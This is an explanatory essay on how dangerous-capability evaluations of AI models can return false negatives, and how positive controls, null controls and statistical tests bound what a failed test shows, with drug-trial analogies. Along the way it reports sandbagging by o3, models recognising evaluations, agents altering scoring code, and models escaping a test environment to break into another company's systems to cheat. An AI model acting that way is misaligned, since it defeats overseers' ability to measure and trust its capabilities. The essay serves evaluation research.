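# Elicitation validity and positive controls in dangerous-capability evaluations

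## What a failed capability test leaves open

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as break into a company's network or help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, such as attacking a mock network or fixing a laboratory protocol, and count how many it completes. This is separate from testing whether the model behaves as its makers intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, because it may obediently help a malicious user.

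Both the companies that build the models and outside bodies run these tests before release. The outside bodies include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS, describes pre-release tests as the core empirical method for gauging the safety of such models. Safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depend on these tests. The frameworks tie the safeguards a model needs to what it can do, so a model that can do little harm needs only ordinary safeguards.

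In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the reassuring result is a failure. People who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) call reasoning from such a failure an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines this as an argument that aims to prove that a model could not perform some dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else stood in its way. The paper also states the underlying assumption that the model is doing the task to the best of its abilities.

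Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot. They propose a statistical remedy, and find that several widely cited negative results rest on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. More trials make evaluators less likely to miss an ability by chance, but they don't help when the test procedure suppresses the ability every time, so a thousand refusals are no better evidence of inability than ten.

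### Causes of a false negative

A failed capability test is a false negative if the model has the ability being tested. This can happen in at least five ordinary ways.

A model may fail a capability test because its safety training leads it to refuse the task. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking exercises, in which an agent (a model that acts step by step with software tools) must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A pass rate alone does not distinguish these attempts from those in which the agent tried and failed.

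A model may fail a capability test because of a software fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses. A fault can also lead an agent to stop trying. Misconfigured tasks in AISI's cyber tests led agents to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the scope of the task, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

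A model may fail a capability test because its tools or prompts are weak. Kirgis and colleagues describe how researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages missing from the benchmark's default set-up.

A model can fail a capability test because the evaluator allowed too few attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. If its true success rate is 30%, an evaluator who allowed one attempt would record a failure seven times in ten, and one who allowed three would see only failures about one time in three. Stopping an attempt too early has much the same effect. AISI's *More compute, more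 capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished this exercise on a budget below 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Many evaluations nonetheless set modest budgets and let the model submit only one answer. When McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) lifted both limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark where they studied the effect.

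A model may be **sandbagging**, or underperforming on purpose to conceal its abilities. Kirgis and colleagues describe an example from tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. According to IAPS, leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, so they have the opportunity to sandbag.

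Sandbagging differs from the other four because a model may choose which tasks to underperform on.

### Elicitation and the case for a control

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, agent software and training that testers use to get the best performance a model is capable of. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes techniques that include using prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line, picking the best of many candidate answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research that found gains comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing used for training.

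Elicitation validity is the degree to which a low score reflects a missing ability rather than a failure to elicit it. Effort alone does not establish elicitation validity. Testers who spend a month on prompts without success still do not know whether the same work would have elicited the ability if the model had it.

Laboratories have long used positive controls to deal with this problem. A technician who tests patients' blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it. If that sample comes up negative, the technician can't conclude from the patients' negative results that they are healthy. In AI testing, a positive control is a task, model or input known in advance to give a positive result if the test procedure works. A control filter is a rule that counts a result only if its positive control succeeded.

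The definition covers three rather different things, and people who say that they "ran a control" may mean any of them.

A **control task** is one that the tested model is known to manage, run in the same set-up as the real test. If an agent that solved a beginner's hacking exercise last week cannot solve it today, something has gone wrong with the set-up. A control task can catch a crashed test environment, a missing tool that both tasks need, or a prompt that confuses this particular model. It cannot catch a mistake in the dangerous task's answer key. It also won't show that the testers allowed too few attempts or too small a budget, unless it is about as demanding as the test. In AISI's data, a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model can still pass an easy control. If the control is harmless and the test is not, the control won't reveal refusals on the test. And a model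 that can tell the two apart can do its best on the control and sandbag on the test.

Making the positive control harder and longer until it resembles the test is the obvious repair, but it leaves little reason to run the test, because a model that passes such a control is already known to manage a task just like the dangerous one.

Testers can keep the task the same and run the whole procedure on a known-positive model, one that certainly has the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls this a positive control and uses it to measure how often the procedure brings out an ability that is present. A low rate can reveal a broken task, a faulty scorer, missing tools, poor prompts or too few attempts. The control cannot reveal problems specific to the tested model, such as refusals, trouble with a particular tool format or sandbagging. If the tested model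 behaves differently once it infers that it is being evaluated, as Kaur notes, the rate measured on the reference model overstates how well the procedure works on the tested model.

Kaur adds that laboratories routinely construct reference models, that almost none report the resulting rate, and that without it a null result "cannot be weighed at all". That last claim is a little strong, since an evaluator can assume a rate and see what follows, though the conclusion is then only as good as the assumption. A harder problem is that there may be no model known to have the ability being tested. There was none for "The Last Ones" until Mythos Preview finished it, and new dangerous abilities are the ones evaluators most want to find. Researchers can create a known positive by deliberately hiding an ability in a model, as they do with password-locked models, which show the ability only when the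 prompt contains a password.

**A reference solution** is a known correct solution that testers feed to the scorer, without running a model, to check that it passes. This takes little effort, so testers can do it for every task. Kirgis and colleagues found two tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a 50-task simulation of customer service, where a programming error made the scorer mark correct actions as wrong. A reference solution would expose that error. It cannot detect problems with refusal, prompts, the number of attempts or sandbagging, because those arise before anything reaches the scorer. It can also miss a bad answer key. In nine other τ-Bench tasks, the official answer broke the policy that the agent was told to follow. If testers use the official answer as the reference solution, it passes, even though an agent that obeys the policy fails. The solution should therefore come from someone who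 has not seen the key.

An evaluator who uses all three will catch most bugs and a good deal of bad elicitation, but can still miss a refusal that only the dangerous task provokes or sandbagging aimed at that task alone. Reading the transcripts usually shows whether a model refused. Selective sandbagging is harder to detect, because a capable model that fails on purpose may look much like one that cannot succeed.

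### The four outcomes

One control and one test have four possible combined results. "Passed" means the model did the task, so a pass on the dangerous-capability test is the worrying result.

| | Dangerous test passed | Dangerous test failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Control passed** | The model has the ability. | Evidence that the ability is missing, as strong as the control is well matched to the test. |
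| **Control failed** | The model still has the ability. The control needs explaining. | Uninformative. The ability may be missing, or the procedure may not work. |

A matched control is one that would fail for the same reasons as the test it is meant to check, and about as readily. The top right cell depends on the control being matched. If the control passes because it is easier, shorter or more benign than the test, its pass is poor evidence that the test would have worked too.

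The left-hand column does not depend on the positive control, because every elicitation problem described above lowers performance. Refusals, missing packages and small budgets do not make an incapable model carry out a 32-step network attack, so if the attack really happened, the elicitation was good enough. It would therefore be a mistake to discard every result whose positive control failed, since that would include the bottom left cell, where a model has shown a dangerous ability despite a faulty set-up.

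A successful attack shows capability only if it really happened, so successes need checking too. Agents have found the answers to hacking exercises in online write-ups, and some have altered the code that scored them. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all of its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores. As far as it knows, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports.

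According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The cheating made their scores on the assigned tasks worthless, but the break-in was fairly good evidence of hacking ability. Testers can also help a model too much. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades a study as "insufficient" if its prompting either artificially induces the capability or suppresses it.

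The asymmetry between success and failure also applies only to whether the model can do the thing at all, not to how often it does it. Suppose 520 prompts yield a single harmful output, and the dispute is whether the model's rate of harmful outputs is 1% or 0.5%. On Kaur's figures, that result favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, because the higher rate should have produced about five harmful outputs.

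### When the control fails

Suppose an evaluator has a model attempt a dangerous task 100 times, each with its own control. The control passes in 60 attempts, and the model succeeds in 12 of those. In the other 40, both the control and the attempt fail. What is the model's success rate?

If 40 of 100 attempts ran in a faulty set-up and 12 of the other 60 succeeded, the evaluator can report the result in three ways. Discarding the 40 gives a success rate of 12 out of 60, or 20%. Counting them as failures gives 12 out of 100, or 12%. Reporting them as unknown, alongside 12 successes and 48 failures, puts the rate over all 100 attempts between 12% and 52%, depending on how many of the 40 would have succeeded in a working set-up.

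Discarding is the simplest form of the control filter, and it can change a result a great deal. When Kirgis and colleagues dropped 25 of the 50 τ-Bench Airline tasks as faulty, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They found the faults by inspection rather than with a control, but the effect on the average is calculated the same way, and in both cases someone has to decide what to discard. Researchers at Amazon checked the tasks separately and agreed with them on 41 of the 50, which is good agreement but leaves nine in dispute. Discarding also means treating the remaining attempts as typical of the discarded ones, which they are not if long attempts crash more often or the most harmful tasks draw the most refusals.

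Scoring a breakdown as a failure makes sense for a product, because an airline's customers don't care why the booking agent froze. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, it means that every bug makes the model look safer. There is some justification for counting refusals as failures, since a released model that refuses attackers is less useful to them. But those refusals are part of the model's safeguards, and they limit its usefulness to attackers only until someone gets around them.

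Reporting the result as uninformative is usually the most accurate choice, though the least satisfying. AISI did this when Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack, aimed at industrial control systems. AISI wrote that the failure did not necessarily show the model to be bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the versions differ, this does not prove that the earlier one had the ability. Research on the inner workings of models has a similar convention. Under the rule in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a negative result supports only the verdict "not established".

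After such a verdict, someone still has to decide whether to release the model. The testers can fix the set-up and rerun the test. If there is no time for that, the developer can apply the safeguards the model would need if it had the ability, though these are an unnecessary burden if it turns out not to.

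## What the filter assumes, in numbers

Suppose a model passes the control but fails the dangerous-capability test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) observes that safety cases often rely on this kind of result. The probability that the model really lacks the ability depends on three numbers, and passing the control does not determine any of them.

### The chance that the ability is there anyway

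Suppose 1,000 models have passed the control and 300 of them have the dangerous ability. Then h, the chance that a model has the ability given that it passed the control, is 0.3.

Elicitation that worked on the control may still fail on the dangerous-capability test. Let q be the chance that elicitation works on that test, given that the model passed the control and has the ability. If q is 0.6, elicitation works for 180 of the 300 models that have the ability.

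The test can miss some of those 180 too, because a model that can do a hard task does not do it every time. Let r be the chance that the test detects the ability when elicitation works. If r is 0.9, the test detects 162 able models, and the other 138 fail the test.

All 700 models without the ability also fail, as long as there are no false positives. So 838 models fail the test, and 138 of them have the ability. A model that passes the control and fails the test still has a 16% chance of being dangerous. In general, that chance is

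h(1 − rq) / (h(1 − rq) + 1 − h)

The numerator counts the able models that fail, and the denominator counts all models that fail. Before the test, the chance that the model was able was 30%, and at q = 0.6 a failure roughly halves it. A failure would lower it to 6% if q were 0.95, but only to 26% if q were 0.2, so the test would hardly be worth running.

The starting point matters as well. This is the chance that the ability is present after a passed control and a failed test, with r held at 0.9:

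| | h = 0.1 | h = 0.3 | h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **q = 0.95** | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| **q = 0.6** | 5% | 16% | 41% |
| **q = 0.2** | 8% | 26% | 55% |

The value of h comes mostly from judgment about how earlier models did and how fast the field is moving, but passing the control also changes it. Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of having the ability, and that the control is passed by 90% of models with the ability and 50% of models without it. If the model passes, its chance of having the ability rises to 31%.

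A control that closely resembles the dangerous test may therefore be no more reassuring than an easy one. It raises q, because elicitation that works on one will probably work on the other, but it also raises h, because a model that can do something so similar is more likely to have the dangerous ability. An easy control with h = 0.3 and q = 0.6 leaves a 16% chance of danger, while a demanding one with h = 0.6 and q = 0.95 leaves 18%. The demanding control is still better, because it gives the evaluator better grounds for the estimate.

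Whether 6% is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur derives the standard rule that if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release a model only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to L. If L is 100, the chance of danger must be about 1% or less. Starting from h = 0.3, that requires rq to be at least 0.977, so r and q must each be close to 0.99, and a q of 0.95 would be too low even with a perfect test.

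An evaluator can raise r by running more attempts. If a model with the ability succeeds on one attempt in ten, 22 attempts give r = 0.9 and 44 give r = 0.99. But more attempts do not raise q if one fault affects them all. At q = 0.6, raising r from 0.9 to 1 only lowers the remaining chance that the ability is present from 16% to 15%.

Treating repeated failures as independent evidence can badly understate the chance of danger. Suppose an evaluator runs the test ten times at r = 0.9 and q = 0.6 and gets ten failures. If the evaluator treats them as independent, the formula gives a chance of danger of about 0.02%. But if the same missing tool spoiled either all ten runs or none of them, the chance is still 15%.

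### Why the control cannot supply q

A passed control shows that elicitation worked on the control task, but q concerns a different task and only models that have the ability. To measure q directly on the models under test, the evaluator would already need to know which of them have the ability, which would make the test unnecessary.

So the evaluator has to argue that what worked on the control would also have worked on the test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on a model's performance on a given task "and similar tasks", so the scope of the bound depends on which tasks count as similar. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* studies the general problem of when a limited set of tests can certify a claim about a whole family of tasks. In one of its settings, where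 a model must perform in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a measure of how far the environments differ.

There is some evidence that elicitation can work on one task and fail on another. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid abilities in models and tried to recover them. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning (further training) recovered the hidden ability. An evaluator who relied on prompts for that task would have missed it, even if the same prompts had worked on a control. Hofstätter and colleagues also note numerous cases in which people elicited a latent ability from a model, sometimes long after its release. This evidence does not give a value for q, but it counts against assuming q is close to 1.

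The value of q also depends on what the elicitation is supposed to match. Redwood Research distinguishes between bounding what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, adding tools or retraining it, and bounding what the model might do if inputs in ordinary use triggered dangerous behaviour. Even among human adversaries, a month of expert prompting may match what a malicious customer who can only prompt the model could achieve, but fall well short of what a thief who has copied the model and can retrain it could achieve, so the same test run can have a high q for one threat and a low q for the other.

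Running the procedure on a known-positive model measures the product rq for that model. The formula needs only this product, but the tested model may respond differently to the procedure.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a lower bound on what AI systems can do. Successes are enough to establish a lower bound, but an upper bound requires values for r and q.

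### When the test passes models that lack the ability

The calculation above assumed that a model without the ability never passes. Small departures from this assumption change the result only slightly. If 10% of the models without the ability passed by luck or by cheating, the 16% would become 18%.

A high false-positive rate can make the test much less informative. Suppose elicitation always works, so that q = 1 and r = 0.9. With no false positives, a failure lowers the chance of danger from 30% to 4%. If 85% of the models without the ability also pass, a failure lowers it only to 22%. Kaur makes the same point about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke harmful output. A high success rate against unsafe models doesn't help distinguish them from safe ones if the attack succeeds as often against both.

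A positive control cannot reveal that a test is too lenient, because it passes either way. Testers need a null control, an input that they know should fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. A common requirement for a simplified description of a physical system is that the description can predict its own future. The researchers tried a description that replaces every state of the system with zero. It predicts its own future perfectly, since the answer is always zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems despite containing no information about any of them.

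### Why an easy control misses weak elicitation

One common reason for a low q is that the control is easier than the test. A simple model shows how much this difference in difficulty can lower q.

Suppose a model's chance of success is a logistic (S-shaped) function of its capability in this set-up minus the task's difficulty. Lowering that difference by one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 0.37. Poor prompts or a missing tool might lower it by one unit on every task.

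Suppose that, with good elicitation, a model passes an easy control 95% of the time and succeeds on a hard dangerous-capability test 27% of the time. The loss lowers the odds of passing the control from 19:1 to about 7:1, so the model still passes it 88% of the time. The same loss lowers the success rate on the dangerous-capability test to 12%, less than half of what it was.

With five attempts at the hard test, a weak set-up lowers the chance of at least one success from 79% to 47%. The control still passes in seven out of eight weak set-ups, so the filter lets those results through.

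A harder control does better when it passes, but it passes less often. Suppose the evaluator begins by thinking it equally likely that elicitation is good or weak by one unit, and runs the control once:

| Control passes with good elicitation | Control passes with weak elicitation | Chance that elicitation was weak, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 48% |
| 50% | 27% | 35% |
| 27% | 12% | 31% |

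The easy control lowers the evaluator's estimate only from 50% to 48%. The control that is as hard as the test lowers it to 31%, but the model fails that control about four times in five, and a strict control filter would discard all of those results.

A better use of a control is to run it many times and compare its pass rate with the rate expected under good elicitation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes statistical power as roughly the probability that a test will detect a true effect, and researchers often call a test underpowered if that probability is below 80%. To reach 80% power at the usual 5% error rate, an evaluator needs about 80 runs to detect a drop in the control's pass rate from 95% to 88%, but only about 30 to detect a drop from 50% to 27%. The most useful control is therefore one that the model passes about half the time.

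Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests of more severe capabilities and tests close to the estimated frontier of what current systems can do. Their aim is early warning, but tests near the frontier could also supply controls of about the right difficulty.

Easy controls do catch outright breakdowns. A loss of six units, which is more like the effect of a crashed test environment than of a clumsy prompt, would cut success on the easy control from 95% to below 5%.

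The logistic curve assumes that a fault lowers performance by the same number of units on both tasks. This assumption favors the control and is often false. For example, if a small token budget cuts off only the longer dangerous task, the control's pass rate stays at 95% however many times the evaluator runs it.

### Which models the filter keeps

The control filter can also mislead when an evaluator uses it to describe a whole group of models, for example to estimate how many current models can help with a cyberattack. The models that pass the control may differ from the group as a whole.

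Suppose 40 of 100 models have the ability. To isolate the problem, suppose the test is perfect for any model that passes the control, so q and r are both 1. If 90% of the able models and 50% of the rest pass the control, the filter keeps 36 able models and 30 others. The evaluator finds the ability in 36 of 66 models and reports 55%.

If we reverse the pass rates, the filter keeps 20 able models and 54 others, so the evaluator reports that 27% of models are able. In both cases the true figure is 40% and the test results contain no errors.

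| | Able models kept | Other models kept | Reported share | Bounds for all 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Able models pass the control more often** | 36 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 55% | 36% to 70% |
| **Able models pass the control less often** | 20 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 27% | 20% to 46% |

The overestimate is the more natural case, because a control for a hacking test is usually another hacking task, and models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. The underestimate is more worrying, and it is also plausible. A developer may put stricter filters on its most capable models, and those filters may block a control that looks like hacking. Models that reason at length may be both more capable and more likely to exceed the control's time limit. A model that hides its abilities across a whole subject would also fail the control, and so be excluded from the count.

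The bias disappears if models with the ability and models without it pass the control at the same rate. If 90% of each group passes, the filter keeps 36 able models and 54 others, and the reported share is the true 40%. But an evaluator can't check that the rates are equal without knowing which of the excluded models have the ability. Clinical researchers face the same difficulty when they drop participants partway through a trial.

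The evaluator can keep the excluded models in the calculation. In the first case, the filter excluded 34 models. If none of them has the ability, the share among all 100 is 36%, and if all of them do, it is 70%. In the second case, the filter excluded 26, and the share lies between 20% and 46%. Both ranges contain the true 40%, but they are wide. The width of each range equals the share of models the filter excluded, so an evaluator who wants a narrower range has to get more models through the control or find out why they failed it.

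*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives a real example from research on the inner workings of language models. The researchers labelled features, which are recurring patterns of activity inside a model, with the word that each seemed to track. They then removed each feature to see whether the model got worse at predicting that word in particular. Across four combinations of model and layer, removal supported the label for 45% of 405 features. Positive controls validated the removal test in only two of the four combinations, where removal supported the label for 40% of features.

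The five-point change is not large, but it could easily have been larger. The figures for the individual combinations range from 24% to 58%, so if the controls had validated a different pair, the filtered estimate could have been as low as 33% or as high as 56%. Reporting all four figures and marking which ones have a working control avoids this problem and has no downside.

### How many failures are enough

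Even with perfect elicitation, a short run of failures says little. If a model succeeds at a rate p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. It is about 5% with 59 failures and no successes, and about 1% with 299 failures and no successes. For large n it is close to 3/n, the "rule of three", which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

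Claude Mythos Preview had ten attempts at "The Last Ones", an exercise in attacking a corporate network. If a model fails all ten attempts at such an exercise, the bound is 26%, so an evaluator can say only that the model probably succeeds less than about a quarter of the time.

How low the bound needs to be depends on how easily an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. That success rate is a serious ability if each attempt costs a few dollars and the target doesn't notice the failures, but it may not be if each attempt takes a month in a laboratory. On Kaur's figures, bounding the rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a success, and bounding it below 0.01% takes nearly 30,000. Evaluators can run that many trials with short prompts, but not with simulated network attacks.

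The trials also have to be independent, and often they are not, because benchmark writers tend to produce many versions of the same question, and a model that fails one version is likely to fail the others. Kaur applies a standard, approximate correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 questions to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 trials then carry roughly as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 1%.

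The same problem is worse when a human expert probes the model. On Kaur's account, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Counting the campaign as a hundred trials would give a bound of 3%, but counting it correctly as one trial gives a bound of 95%, which is useless.

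Evaluators also need to say what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. The card reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of bad responses. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response from what Anthropic published.

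### Testing for absence

In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn these ideas into a formal test. The evaluator chooses a threshold p0, the success rate at which the ability would become a concern. The starting hypothesis is that the model's true rate is at least p0, and the evaluator must collect enough evidence to reject it. This suits a safety claim because an evaluator with too little evidence cannot conclude that the ability is absent.

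They derive exact tests for small samples, together with power curves, which show how often a test of a given size would reach the verdict "absent" when that verdict is correct. Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate. Ten failures in a row are too few to show that a model is below it, because a model exactly at the threshold would produce them 60% of the time. Fifty-nine failures are enough. But a model with a true rate of 1% would fail all 59 trials only 55% of the time, so the evaluator would often fail to establish that it is below the threshold. An exact test can allow for a few successes. With 124 trials and up to two successes permitted, the same model passes 87% of the time, and the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold stays below 5%.

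Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also find that a sequential probability ratio test gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. The test updates the evidence after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. In the example above, which compares a true rate of 1% with a threshold of 5%, a standard version of the test would stop after 68 failures in a row instead of running all 124 trials. Each success along the way would take about 39 more failures to offset.

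Savings on this scale are worth having for long agent tasks. AISI tested its early-stopping tool, optstop, on public benchmarks and reports that it saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials without affecting the score estimates. As AISI acknowledges, those percentages depend on how many trials the evaluator planned. They also come from estimating ordinary benchmark scores, so they shouldn't be used to predict the savings when the goal is to rule out a rare success.

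The third result concerns testing several abilities at once. Suppose an evaluator tests ten abilities, each with a 5% risk of wrongly declaring it absent, and the model is at the threshold on all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong declaration is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so the limit for each ability falls to 0.5%, which takes 104 clean trials instead of 59. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on Simes's work, which is less strict when several results are strong.

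This correction matters when the evaluator reports a separate verdict for each ability and someone may act on any one of them. It isn't needed if the developer will claim only that all ten abilities are absent. That claim is false if even one dangerous ability is present, and the test for that ability has at most a 5% chance of missing it.

The abstract does not name the widely cited evaluations that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider underpowered. Their charge is plausible, because few tests of long tasks allow close to 59 attempts. But it also depends on which threshold the reader assumes, since a policy claim that a model "cannot" carry out an attack does not specify p0.

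All of these tests bound only the rate at which the model succeeds under the evaluator's procedure, and an attacker may have a better one. Suppose the procedure has a recovery rate of one half, meaning that it brings out only half of the successes that full elicitation would. A model that could succeed 10% of the time then succeeds 5% of the time in the test. Every bound must therefore double, so 59 clean trials rule out rates above about 10% instead of 5%, and 299 rule out rates above 2% instead of 1%. The evaluator would need 119 clean trials to restore the 5% bound. Researchers can measure recovery rates in models with a deliberately hidden ability, so evaluators could make this correction in practice.

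Doubling the bound is correct only if the procedure loses successes at random across attempts. A recovery rate of one half could also mean that the procedure works fully on half of all models and not at all on the other half. In that case, no number of trials gives a 95% bound, because a model that would succeed on every attempt with full elicitation still has a 50% chance of failing every trial.

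## Drug trials and experiments with people

Drug regulators had to deal with uninformative negative results long before AI evaluators did. A trial that produces such a result may lack what regulators call **assay sensitivity**, the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The standard account is *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of an international guideline usually called ICH E10.

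### Why "no difference" is ambiguous

Suppose a company gives half the patients in a trial its new antidepressant and the other half an old one that doctors already trust. After four weeks, 60% of each group has improved. This doesn't show that the new drug works, even though it did as well as a drug that works, because depression often lifts without treatment. If 60% of these patients would also have improved on dummy pills, neither drug had any effect in this trial.

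Poor assay sensitivity is not a concern when a trial finds a difference, because the difference itself proves that the trial could detect one. When a trial finds no difference, the consequences depend on its aim. A superiority trial aims to show that a new drug is better than the alternative, so poor assay sensitivity hides the benefit of a good drug. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that the new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, so poor assay sensitivity can make an ineffective drug appear to meet that standard. Dangerous-capability evaluations resemble non-inferiority trials because a test that cannot detect anything produces the reassuring result.

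The FDA points out that patients who skip their pills, or who never had the disease, shrink the observed difference between treatments. A company therefore has less incentive to prevent these problems in a non-inferiority trial than in a superiority trial. It still has some incentive to reduce error, because some kinds of error add noise, which makes non-inferiority harder to show. An AI developer that hopes its model will fail a test is in a similar position, because weak prompts and missing tools make failure more likely.

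In one antidepressant trial, 40% of patients on tryptophan, an amino acid, responded, compared with 55% of those on the established drug amitriptyline. The investigators treated the two rates as essentially equal and concluded that tryptophan was effective, but other studies failed to confirm this.

The antidepressant nomifensine was also compared with a standard drug, imipramine. In a four-week trial, 100 depressed outpatients took nomifensine and 56 took imipramine, and nomifensine reduced symptoms at least as well. That result leaves the same doubt as the tryptophan trial, but nomifensine was also tested against placebo. *Comparison of nomifensine and placebo* (Taeuber, 1977) reviewed three placebo-controlled trials, in patients with neurotic depression, patients with psychotic depression and elderly patients with depressive symptoms. Nomifensine did better than placebo in all three. Comparison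 with an established drug therefore led to the right conclusion for nomifensine and probably to the wrong one for tryptophan, and no one could have distinguished the two cases from the two-arm comparisons alone.

### What a placebo arm adds

A three-arm trial randomly assigns patients to the new drug, the old drug or a placebo. The old drug is the positive control, and its advantage over placebo shows whether this particular trial could detect an effective drug. The improvement rates below are invented, and they assume a trial large enough to rule out chance:

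| Nomifensine | Imipramine | Placebo | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 35% | Both drugs work. |
| 35% | 60% | 35% | The trial could detect an effective drug, and nomifensine showed no effect. |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The trial could not detect an effective drug, so its result for nomifensine is uninformative. |
| 60% | 35% | 35% | Nomifensine works, although imipramine did nothing in this trial. |

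Without the placebo arm, the first and third rows would look identical. Nomifensine does no better than placebo in the second and third rows, and only the imipramine arm shows whether the drug was ineffective or the trial was insensitive. In the last row, the positive control fails but the positive result is still valid, as it is when a model carries out an attack in a faulty test set-up.

The third row is a realistic possibility. FDA lists depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions in which drugs known to be effective often fail to beat placebo in well-controlled trials. One trial in general practice led its investigators to conclude that imipramine was ineffective.

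The guideline also covers trials meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect. These trials are the closest match to a dangerous-capability evaluation. If patients on the drug and patients on placebo suffer the side effect equally often, the drug may be safe, or the trial may have been unable to detect the harm. FDA advises that such a trial should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect. The equivalent in AI testing is a known-positive model.

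The main objection to placebo arms is ethical. Under the guideline, a placebo is generally inappropriate if an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. EFSPI (2024), a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, argues that the guideline is biased towards placebo, that its alternative designs don't resolve the ethical problem, and that placebo trials will become harder to run because most fields of medicine now have effective treatments. AI evaluators don't face this objection in software tests, because they can test a model with or without help and nobody misses out on treatment.

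### Relying on past trials

Where a placebo would be unethical, researchers rely on earlier trials that compared the old drug with a placebo. They assume that the old drug would have the same advantage over a placebo in the present trial. Statisticians call this the **constancy assumption**.

Suppose an old drug has reliably beaten placebo by at least 10 percentage points. A trial comparing it with a new drug, but not with placebo, shows with high confidence that the new drug is at most 8 points worse. If the old drug still has its 10-point advantage, the new drug beats placebo by at least 2 points. But if that advantage has shrunk to 5 points, the new drug could be 3 points worse than placebo, and the trial data would look the same.

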